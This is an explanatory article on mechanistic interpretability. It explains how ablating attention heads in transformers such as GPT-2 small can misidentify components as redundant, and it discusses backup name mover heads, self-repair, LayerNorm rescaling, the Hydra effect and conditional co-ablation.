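# Backup heads and redundancy in transformers: telling spare components from components that serve other inputs

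## What attention heads, circuits and redundancy are

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, consists of many small units. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how, often remove a unit and measure how much the output changes. When the output hardly changes, which is common, they tend to call the unit redundant, or a backup if it becomes more active when another unit is missing. Either label can be wrong, because the measurement covers only the inputs in the experiment, and the unit may have a regular function on others.

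The best-known case is a group of eight "backup name mover heads" in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Although the model is tiny and old by current standards, interpretability researchers know it better than almost any other. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the circuit containing these heads as a reference case.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

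A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the process by following a single token. The model first turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers that holds general information about the token and its position but nothing about its neighbours. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one token position at a time.

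Every head and MLP reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Components never overwrite the stream, so a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

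Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At each position a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. To say that a head "attends" to a word means that the word gets a large weight. The head's output at position i is

hᵢ = W · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and W is a matrix that training has fixed. Where a head attends and what it then writes are separate matters, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so two heads can attend to the same name and do opposite things with it. Heads in one layer also work independently of each other. Removing one leaves the others in that layer exactly as they were. Heads in later layers, however, read the altered sum, and their outputs may change in response.

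The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so "9.6" is head 6 of layer 9.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the comparison. We can therefore measure how much a single head added to a particular token's logit. This is the head's direct effect, which excludes its influence through later components.

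Most of the experiments on name mover heads report the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two answers. Probabilities also distort the size of a contribution, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the probability the rest of the model had already produced. However, the logit difference grows just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's rises, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

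Ablating a component means running the model with that component's output replaced, for instance by zeros or by its average over many inputs. The resulting change in the logit difference is a measure of how much the component mattered.

### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

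"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. A simple way to get the answer is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 generated sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference between them averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because around half of the total probability went to words that were neither name.

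A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI that uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
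| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Write the answer more strongly after ablation of the three name movers |

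The first step happens at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads detect the same repetition indirectly. A previous token head has stored at "went" the information that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that information. In ordinary text, induction heads use this kind of match to continue a repeated passage by raising the score of the word that came next the first time. In IOI, their output indicates the position of the earlier "John".

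At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output steers the name mover heads' attention away from both occurrences of "John", leaving "Mary". The name movers copy whatever they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

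The two negative name movers attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers already favour a token that has appeared before, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of the head's effect on that text to this mechanism, which reduces the model's overall prediction error. In an IOI sentence, the name movers already favour the earlier word "Mary", so the head suppresses it even though it is the right answer. IOI sentences alone could not have shown that this suppression is useful on other text.

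Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from fifteen templates, each in two orders. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the example above follows the pattern ABBA, with names in the order Mary, John, John and the answer Mary. Swapping the first two names gives BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", but the subject, John, now comes first. One reason to test on both orders is that a head that always copied the first name in the sentence would get every ABBA sentence right and every BABA sentence wrong.

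The order of the names also affects how the circuit works, because much of the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on is about position. Wang and colleagues took the output of these heads from a sentence with the first two names swapped and inserted it into the original. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Output from a sentence with the same name order but unrelated names reduced the difference only to 2.45. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits one sentence at a time and found that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on name order. An average over a mixed set of IOI sentences therefore combines inputs that the model processes differently.

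Twenty-six heads is a lot for a three-step procedure. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly. This suggests that the task itself does not require so many heads, although the comparison is loose because that model handled two artificial templates, whereas GPT-2 small has to predict all sorts of text with the same heads. Some of the extra heads in GPT-2 small may be spare capacity, and some may have other jobs but also contribute to this task.

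### What "redundant" means

A component is redundant on a set of inputs D if ablating it changes the model's average logit difference on D very little. How small the change must be is a matter of convention. People often leave out "on D" in casual use, but a component that is redundant on one set of inputs may not be redundant on another.

Quite different components can have little effect when ablated alone. One is a **backup**, which matters little on an input until another component is removed. McDougall and colleagues define backup heads as heads that respond to the ablation of a head by imitating its behaviour. Ablating only the backup has almost no effect because the component it would replace is still there.

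A **specialist** matters on some inputs and not on others. If D contains none of the inputs where it matters, ablating it won't hurt performance on D either. Head 0.10 is a possible example. Wang and colleagues looked for duplicate token heads by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, and 0.10 did not stand out. On web text, however, it attended to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word when that word was a name. This observation came from an informal look at attention patterns, not an ablation, so it doesn't show that the model needs 0.10 for names. But a search limited to random tokens would have missed the head.

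The third possibility is that the component may be irrelevant to the task, as most heads presumably are to most tasks. Ablating it alone has roughly the same small effect as ablating a backup or a component that specializes in other inputs.

A **duplicate** does the same work as another component, on the same inputs and at the same time. Unlike a backup's, its activity is visible in the intact model. Removing one of a pair may also hurt performance substantially. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads come close to being duplicates on IOI, since according to Wang and colleagues both groups signal that "John" is repeated and where it first appeared. With only the 26-head circuit running, the logit difference is about 3.1. Removing the duplicate token heads lowers it to 0.60, and removing the induction heads lowers it to 0.97, so neither group is spare even though their jobs overlap.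 Duplicates do look redundant where later components need only one of the two signals, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate.

Components with small individual effects can also have a large joint effect without any backup. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, only the first made much difference to IOI. Ablating the other eleven together lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, to −1.1. That is a little over 0.4 per layer, so eleven modest contributions that add up would be enough to produce the fall.

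These labels can overlap. A head can be a backup on the sentence about Mary and John and be indispensable on some other kind of text. Wang and colleagues suggest this in a footnote, where they say that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts and that redundancy more likely appears when researchers examine a narrow slice of what a model does. They offer no experiment to support this, but the reasoning is sensible. Training adjusts a component according to its effect on prediction errors, so there would be no basis for adjusting a component that never affected any prediction.

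Removing the eight backup name mover heads has only a small effect on IOI sentences, which could have several explanations. The heads may be dormant spares that matter only when the model is damaged. They may do regular work on text unrelated to IOI. Or they may handle particular cases within IOI, perhaps one of the two name orders, and averaging over a mixed set of sentences may hide this. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing whether a component that looks spare on one set of inputs is needed on another.

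## Removing one component and measuring the loss

In 2019, two research groups tested for redundancy by removing attention heads from translation models, and both concluded that the models could do without many of them.

### How many heads a model can lose

Michel, Levy and Neubig (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, 2019) replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in a trained English-to-French model. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 raised it. In most layers a single head was enough, but keeping only one in the last layer that connects the encoder to the decoder, the half that writes the translation, lowered the score by more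 than 13 points.

Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", so the effects of single removals can't simply be added up. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with those they estimated to be least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without a noticeable decline. BERT, which they tested on judging whether one sentence implies another, could lose about 40%. Beyond those points performance dropped sharply. They also warned that their test sets were specific and rather small. On a second test set for each model, the effects of removing a head correlated with the original effects at above 0.5. This is decent evidence that the most important heads stay important, but it is also consistent with some heads doing nothing on one kind of text and something on another.

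Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. They attached a gate to each head, penalized open gates and continued to train the encoder, so the remaining heads could adjust as others were removed. The experiment therefore shows that ten heads are enough after further training, but not that the other 38 were unused before pruning. The last heads to be pruned had recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

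More recent work on language models also finds that many heads can be removed with little loss, depending on which ones are chosen. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), removing 128 of a model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The baseline accuracy was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 72%, so the experiment could have missed a loss of several points. Removing 512 heads lowered accuracy to 37%, or to 28% when the heads removed were ones that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Removing far fewer heads can do comparable damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on grade-school maths problems by about 41%, while zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

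*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20–25% of their layers, though the damage was greater when they had to write out a multi-step solution. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that a layer's apparent importance depends on the task, the metric and the model. The 2019 observation therefore still holds, but only for performance on a particular test.

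### Choices that affect the result

An experimenter has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place, how to measure the loss and which inputs to use.

The effect of removing a large unit is easy to measure, but the unit may contain parts with opposite functions. The attention heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small include a name mover (10.0), a negative name mover (10.7) and four of the eight backup name movers. Ablating the whole layer would remove all of them, so the result would be hard to interpret.

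The most common replacements are zeros, an average and the component's output on another input:

- **Zero ablation** requires no extra data and corresponds to what happens when a developer deletes a head to save computation. But part of a head's output may be nearly the same on every input, and later components have trained with that constant part present. Taking it away can cause damage unrelated to any information the head was carrying.
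- **Mean ablation** keeps the constant part and removes what varies from input to input. However, an average of many outputs may not resemble any output the head actually produces.
- **Resample ablation** avoids this by using the head's real output on a different input. The drawback is noise, because the replacement carries information about that other input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that results varied substantially with the replacement prompt, so they averaged over 15.

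Sometimes the choice makes little difference. For the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, mean ablation cost 36% and zero ablation 41%, which is within the variation between samples. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these methods remove different and usually unmeasured amounts of information. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in a single attribute. If m is the midpoint between a component's activations on the two statements and Δ is the difference between them, they set the activation to

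a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The factor λ scales the part of the component's activation that distinguishes the true statement from the false one. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at λ = 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activation for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation correspond to a different λ on each prompt, and for resample ablation λ depends on which prompt supplied the replacement activation.

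The damage from replacing the S-inhibition heads' output depended on which sentence the replacement came from. Output from a sentence with the first two names swapped did far more damage than output from a sentence with unrelated names in the same order, because it directed the name movers to the wrong name. Resampling from a sentence with the opposite answer therefore measures the effect of misleading information, which can be far larger than the effect of missing information.

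As for the metric, accuracy and BLEU register a loss only when the model's output changes. The right name's lead on IOI sentences is usually so large that removing a head that contributes a whole logit would seldom change which name comes out ahead. The logit difference would register the loss. But an average of logit differences can still conceal a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Michel and colleagues ran into this when they ranked heads for pruning. Their importance score for head h was

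I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's loss on an input, ξ_h is a switch that multiplies the head's output, and E is the average over inputs. The absolute value turned out to be crucial, since without it the positive and negative effects cancelled.

The measured loss also depends on the inputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed that heads tend to have a significant direct effect on only a small share of tokens. An average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head has very little direct effect, so for much of their analysis they kept only the 2% of tokens on which a given head had its largest direct effect.

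### Self-repair

Even a carefully designed ablation can understate what a component was doing. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. In practice it often falls by less, because later components respond to the change. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the logit would credit the head with less than half of its direct contribution.

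The formula suits heads that affect the output directly. A head that acts through later heads, like the S-inhibition heads in IOI, has little direct effect, but ablating it may disrupt the components that depend on it, and the formula then gives negative self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call cases where a head has a positive direct effect but negative self-repair "downstream breakage" and exclude them from their study.

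Earlier evidence for self-repair came from narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also occurs on ordinary text. They used the open model Pythia-1B and 1 million tokens of The Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on. They resample-ablated each head separately and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. For many heads, the logit fell by clearly less than the direct effect, and they found the same in other models of various sizes.

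The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still lowered the logit somewhat on average. The amount of repair also varied enormously between tokens. Later layers could restore almost none of a head's direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the logit would change after ablation. A statement like "later layers restore 70% of what a head contributes" would be wrong for most heads on most tokens.

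### Rescaling

Rushing and Nanda also saw repair after ablating heads in Pythia's last layer. This is odd because the attention heads and the MLP in a Pythia layer work in parallel, so nothing comes after a last-layer head except LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model compares it with the vocabulary.

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the vector shorter. Dividing by the new, smaller number S′ then enlarges everything that is left. For a last-layer head, the change in the logit is

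Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the existing logit and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale can produce almost all of the repair in the earlier example, even though no head or neuron has changed its behaviour.

The type of ablation affects how often the scaling factor shrinks. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the factor shrank on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

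It is uncertain how much self-repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, rescaling would account for about 0.15 under the first description and 0.09 under the second. They also had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they recommend treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

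Rescaling should matter less for the logit difference because it multiplies the gap between two answers instead of the whole logit. With a gap of 3.5, the same 2% change restores only 0.07. This may partly explain why studies that measure this gap report smaller contributions from rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the ten heads that contributed most to IOI in GPT-2 XL. Rescaling accounted for about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

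### Less suppression and more copying

A later component can also produce self-repair by subtracting less from a logit. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the logit, and a later component responds to that head's output by subtracting 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. Without the head, the later component subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

After a head is ablated, MLP neurons that had been lowering the correct token's logit may lower it less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a small number of neurons account for much of it. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually behaved this way. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons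 differed between prompts. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens, so a neuron that contributes heavily to the repair on one prompt may contribute nothing on another.

In IOI, the same thing happens with the two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Nearly all of their share occurred because copy suppression stopped once there was no copied name to suppress.

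McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Removing the name movers makes the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it more strongly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, head 10.6 added 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the primary name movers were removed. The head was already active in the intact model, where 29% of its attention went to "Mary".

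It is unclear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary" out of the change that the backup heads receive, and most of the heads behaved much as before. That part could signal to a later head that the answer is already in place, but some other information in the name movers' output must control the backup heads. The researchers did not identify it.

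Gupta and colleagues separate these sources of repair with a simple accounting identity:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution lost by ablating the heads. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of rescaling. For the ten heads in GPT-2 XL, R was 0.32 logits and B was 0.51. Because B is a net change, some of those other heads and MLPs may have made the fall larger.

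They then compared Pythia models of different sizes at the point where the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the combined responses restored about 0.55, leaving the right name slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing. Much of the difference came from copy suppression, which normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model has more suppression to lose. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. Repair declined similarly with size in OPT, another model family.

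This is a problem for claims about pruning, because heads that make the same direct contribution can look redundant in a small model and necessary in a large one. But these experiments tested only one task and involved removing heads in groups, so they don't establish that large models generally compensate less for removed heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues had earlier found substantial repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each of the model's 32 layers, they measured the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and its total effect, which is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output.

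For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

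Late MLP layers also contributed to the compensation. Many of them lowered the top answer's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Around the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less. At earlier layers, other attention layers contributed more of the response, so the name "Hydra" fits better there.

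Rushing and Nanda found much less regular results for single heads on ordinary text. This may be partly because the factual prompts resemble each other much more than random passages from The Pile do. Ablating a whole layer also combines the effects of many heads, which could smooth out some of the noise.

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody removes a model's layers during normal use. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

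### Repair as a by-product

A simpler possibility is that much of what looks like repair is not a learned response to damage. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the LayerNorm result made them doubt this. Ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and its training gives no reason to expect sensible behavior there. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scaling factor fixed while ablating. Either would reduce the artificial repair from rescaling, but later heads and neurons could still change.

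Those changes may also be part of the model's ordinary operation. A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal disappears or responds in proportion to that signal all the time. Ahmad and colleagues tried to find out by varying the signal in steps, using the λ scale described above. They fitted the contribution E of a later component r to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

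Here own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ_r is the slope. A negative slope means the component contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. Across four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

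Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. That describes copy suppression well, but it is less convincing for the backup name movers. A head can have a negative slope and still support the right answer throughout, as head 10.6 seems to, contributing 0.07 before the ablation and 0.21 after it. The straight lines do count against the idea of a head that stays off until another one fails.

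Components often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. When they scaled down a layer's output, the next layer's reversal shrank almost linearly. Ablating a layer in these models would therefore change the next layer's output even if the model had no mechanism for dealing with damage. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI results.

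Another possible explanation is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be capable of the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. In support, they found heads whose direct effect shrank when they added the head's own output to its input. However, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, although this is only an informal observation. If the hypothesis is right, a backup head is an ordinary head whose job another head usually does first, and Rushing and Nanda mention seeing the IOI backup heads copy names on more general text.

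### What a small effect leaves open

A small loss after ablation can mean different things depending on the head's direct effect. If the direct effect was large, the head was active on those inputs and something else offset its removal, so it would be wrong to call the head idle. Whether it counts as important depends partly on the definition, and Rushing and Nanda say that the "true effect" of a fully repaired head is unclear. They are not too worried about this when the aim is to find a circuit, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the main heads should still stand out. Borderline heads could be misclassified.

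If the direct effect was also small, we learn very little from the test. The head could be a backup, a specialist or irrelevant to the task, or it could have sizeable effects in both directions that cancel out when averaged.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a model with 16 heads in its first layer answers 84.3% of test items correctly. Zeroing head 3 alone lowers accuracy to 83.1%, a loss that looks negligible. Zeroing heads 6, 14 and 15 one at a time lowers it to 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6% respectively. But zeroing all four together lowers it to 15.1%, almost as low as zeroing every head in the layer, while zeroing four other heads makes no difference.

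Removing the four heads one at a time produces accuracy losses that add up to about 37 percentage points, while removing them together produces a loss of 69. Backup behaviour could explain the excess, but so could the use of accuracy as the metric, since the right answer's lead over the alternatives can shrink considerably before the model's answer changes. The experiment did not include a run with only the other three heads removed, so head 3 could be a backup for them or have no part in the task.

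## Removing components together to find backups

Whether head 3 is a backup for heads 6, 14 and 15 depends on how much removing it hurts performance once those three are gone. The simplest version of this test uses two components. Suppose a model can copy a name to its output along either of two separate paths. Wang and colleagues use this as their running example, with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR operation. Removing one path does nothing, because the other still delivers the name, but removing both breaks the behaviour. A researcher who tested the paths one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

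The interaction between two components u and s captures what the single removals miss:

I(u, s) = L(u, s) − L(u) − L(s)

Here L is the loss from removing whatever is in the brackets. If the two components together are worth 1 logit, the possibilities are:

| How the components combine | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
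| The model needs both (AND) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Their contributions add up | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction is a sign of redundancy, but two duplicates produce it just as readily as a component and its backup.

### The discovery of the backup name movers

Most classes in the IOI circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed some name movers. To check, they ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. To their surprise, the model still did the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

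They then measured every head's direct effect again, using a technique they call path patching. For one head at a time, they replaced what it sends to the output with what it would send on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They held all other heads at their original outputs, so the head could not affect the output through them. With the three primary heads removed, heads that had made small contributions now made the largest ones. Even head 10.7, a negative name mover, now supported the correct name.

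Some of the heads on the new list were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Only four of the eight behave much like the primary heads.

The selection has another problem besides the 2% threshold. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head that had been contributing 2% all along would qualify. This matters for heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as primary heads 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before the third, 10.0, so removing the primary heads can't change their outputs. The effect of those outputs may still change, because later MLPs and the final rescaling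 step handle them in a different context.

Wang and colleagues checked that each of the eight backup heads contributes something. They ran the circuit alone, without the three primary heads, and got a logit difference of 2.11. Removing backups one after another lowered it to 1.88 (without 10.10), 1.65 (10.6), 1.49 (10.2), 1.37 (10.1), 0.95 (11.2) and 0.81 (9.7). The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, so the drops don't rank the heads. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 needed a different test, in which the negative name movers were also absent. Each then accounted for 0.04, or about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

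### Completeness

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still lack half of the mechanism. Let M be the whole model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is mean-ablated. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where a smaller gap is better. The gap for their circuit is 0.46, or 13% of F(M), which is 3.56. In the OR example, however, a circuit with only one of the two paths would have a gap of zero.

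The same thing happened in practice when Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit for comparison, which left out all the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it looks better than the circuit with backups if judged on faithfulness alone.

Their remedy is a second criterion, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

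should be small. The symbol ∖ means "without", so the test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compares what is left. In the OR example, let C contain only the first path and let K be that path. The circuit now has nothing left, while the model still gets the answer through the second path. The score equals the whole behaviour, and the missing path is exposed.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They removed ten random sets and each whole class of heads in turn. The resulting gaps were all small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The smaller circuit did noticeably worse on both tests.

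Wang and colleagues also ran a greedy search for subsets that would make the gap large. Starting with no heads removed, they drew ten heads at random, added the most damaging one to K, and repeated. The largest gap they found was 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets contained two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). They could not interpret these mixtures. The smaller circuit had similarly large gaps under this search, so including the backups helped with the obvious removals but not with the worst ones. Something outside the 26 heads must be able to support IOI when particular combinations are missing, but the search does not identify it.

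### Conditional co-ablation

The search becomes much easier if a researcher already knows which heads are primary. It is then enough to find the heads that matter more once the primary ones are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint from July 2026, introduces a ranking method for this purpose called CoAx. In its main test, the primary set S consists of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the candidates are the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. The procedure is as follows:

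1. Run the intact model and record the logits z₀.
2. Ablate candidate u alone. Its effect with the primary heads present is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate the primary heads together and record the logits z(S).
4. Ablate u as well. Its effect with the primary heads removed is δ(u|S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
5. Convert both effects to a size, E, and subtract:

growth(u) = E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u))

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability pᵢ that the intact model gave each token, and averaged over prompts:

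E(δ) = average of Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where δ̄ is the weighted mean change. If an ablation lowers every logit equally, the probabilities stay the same and E is zero. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer.

A backup has a small effect at step 2 and a larger one at step 4, so it gets a high score. An irrelevant head has little effect at either step, so it scores about zero. A head that is equally important at both steps also scores about zero, because the ranking is meant to find heads whose effect changes.

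The subtraction is closely related to the interaction formula. With a single primary head s, the change in u's effect is

δ(u|s) − δ(u) = δ(u, s) − δ(s) − δ(u)

and the right-hand side is the pairwise interaction, applied to logits. With three primary heads, u has three pairwise interactions with them, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of all seven, so there is no need to measure them separately. The whole ranking takes 283 evaluations of the model on the prompt set, compared with 567 for the pairwise interactions alone.

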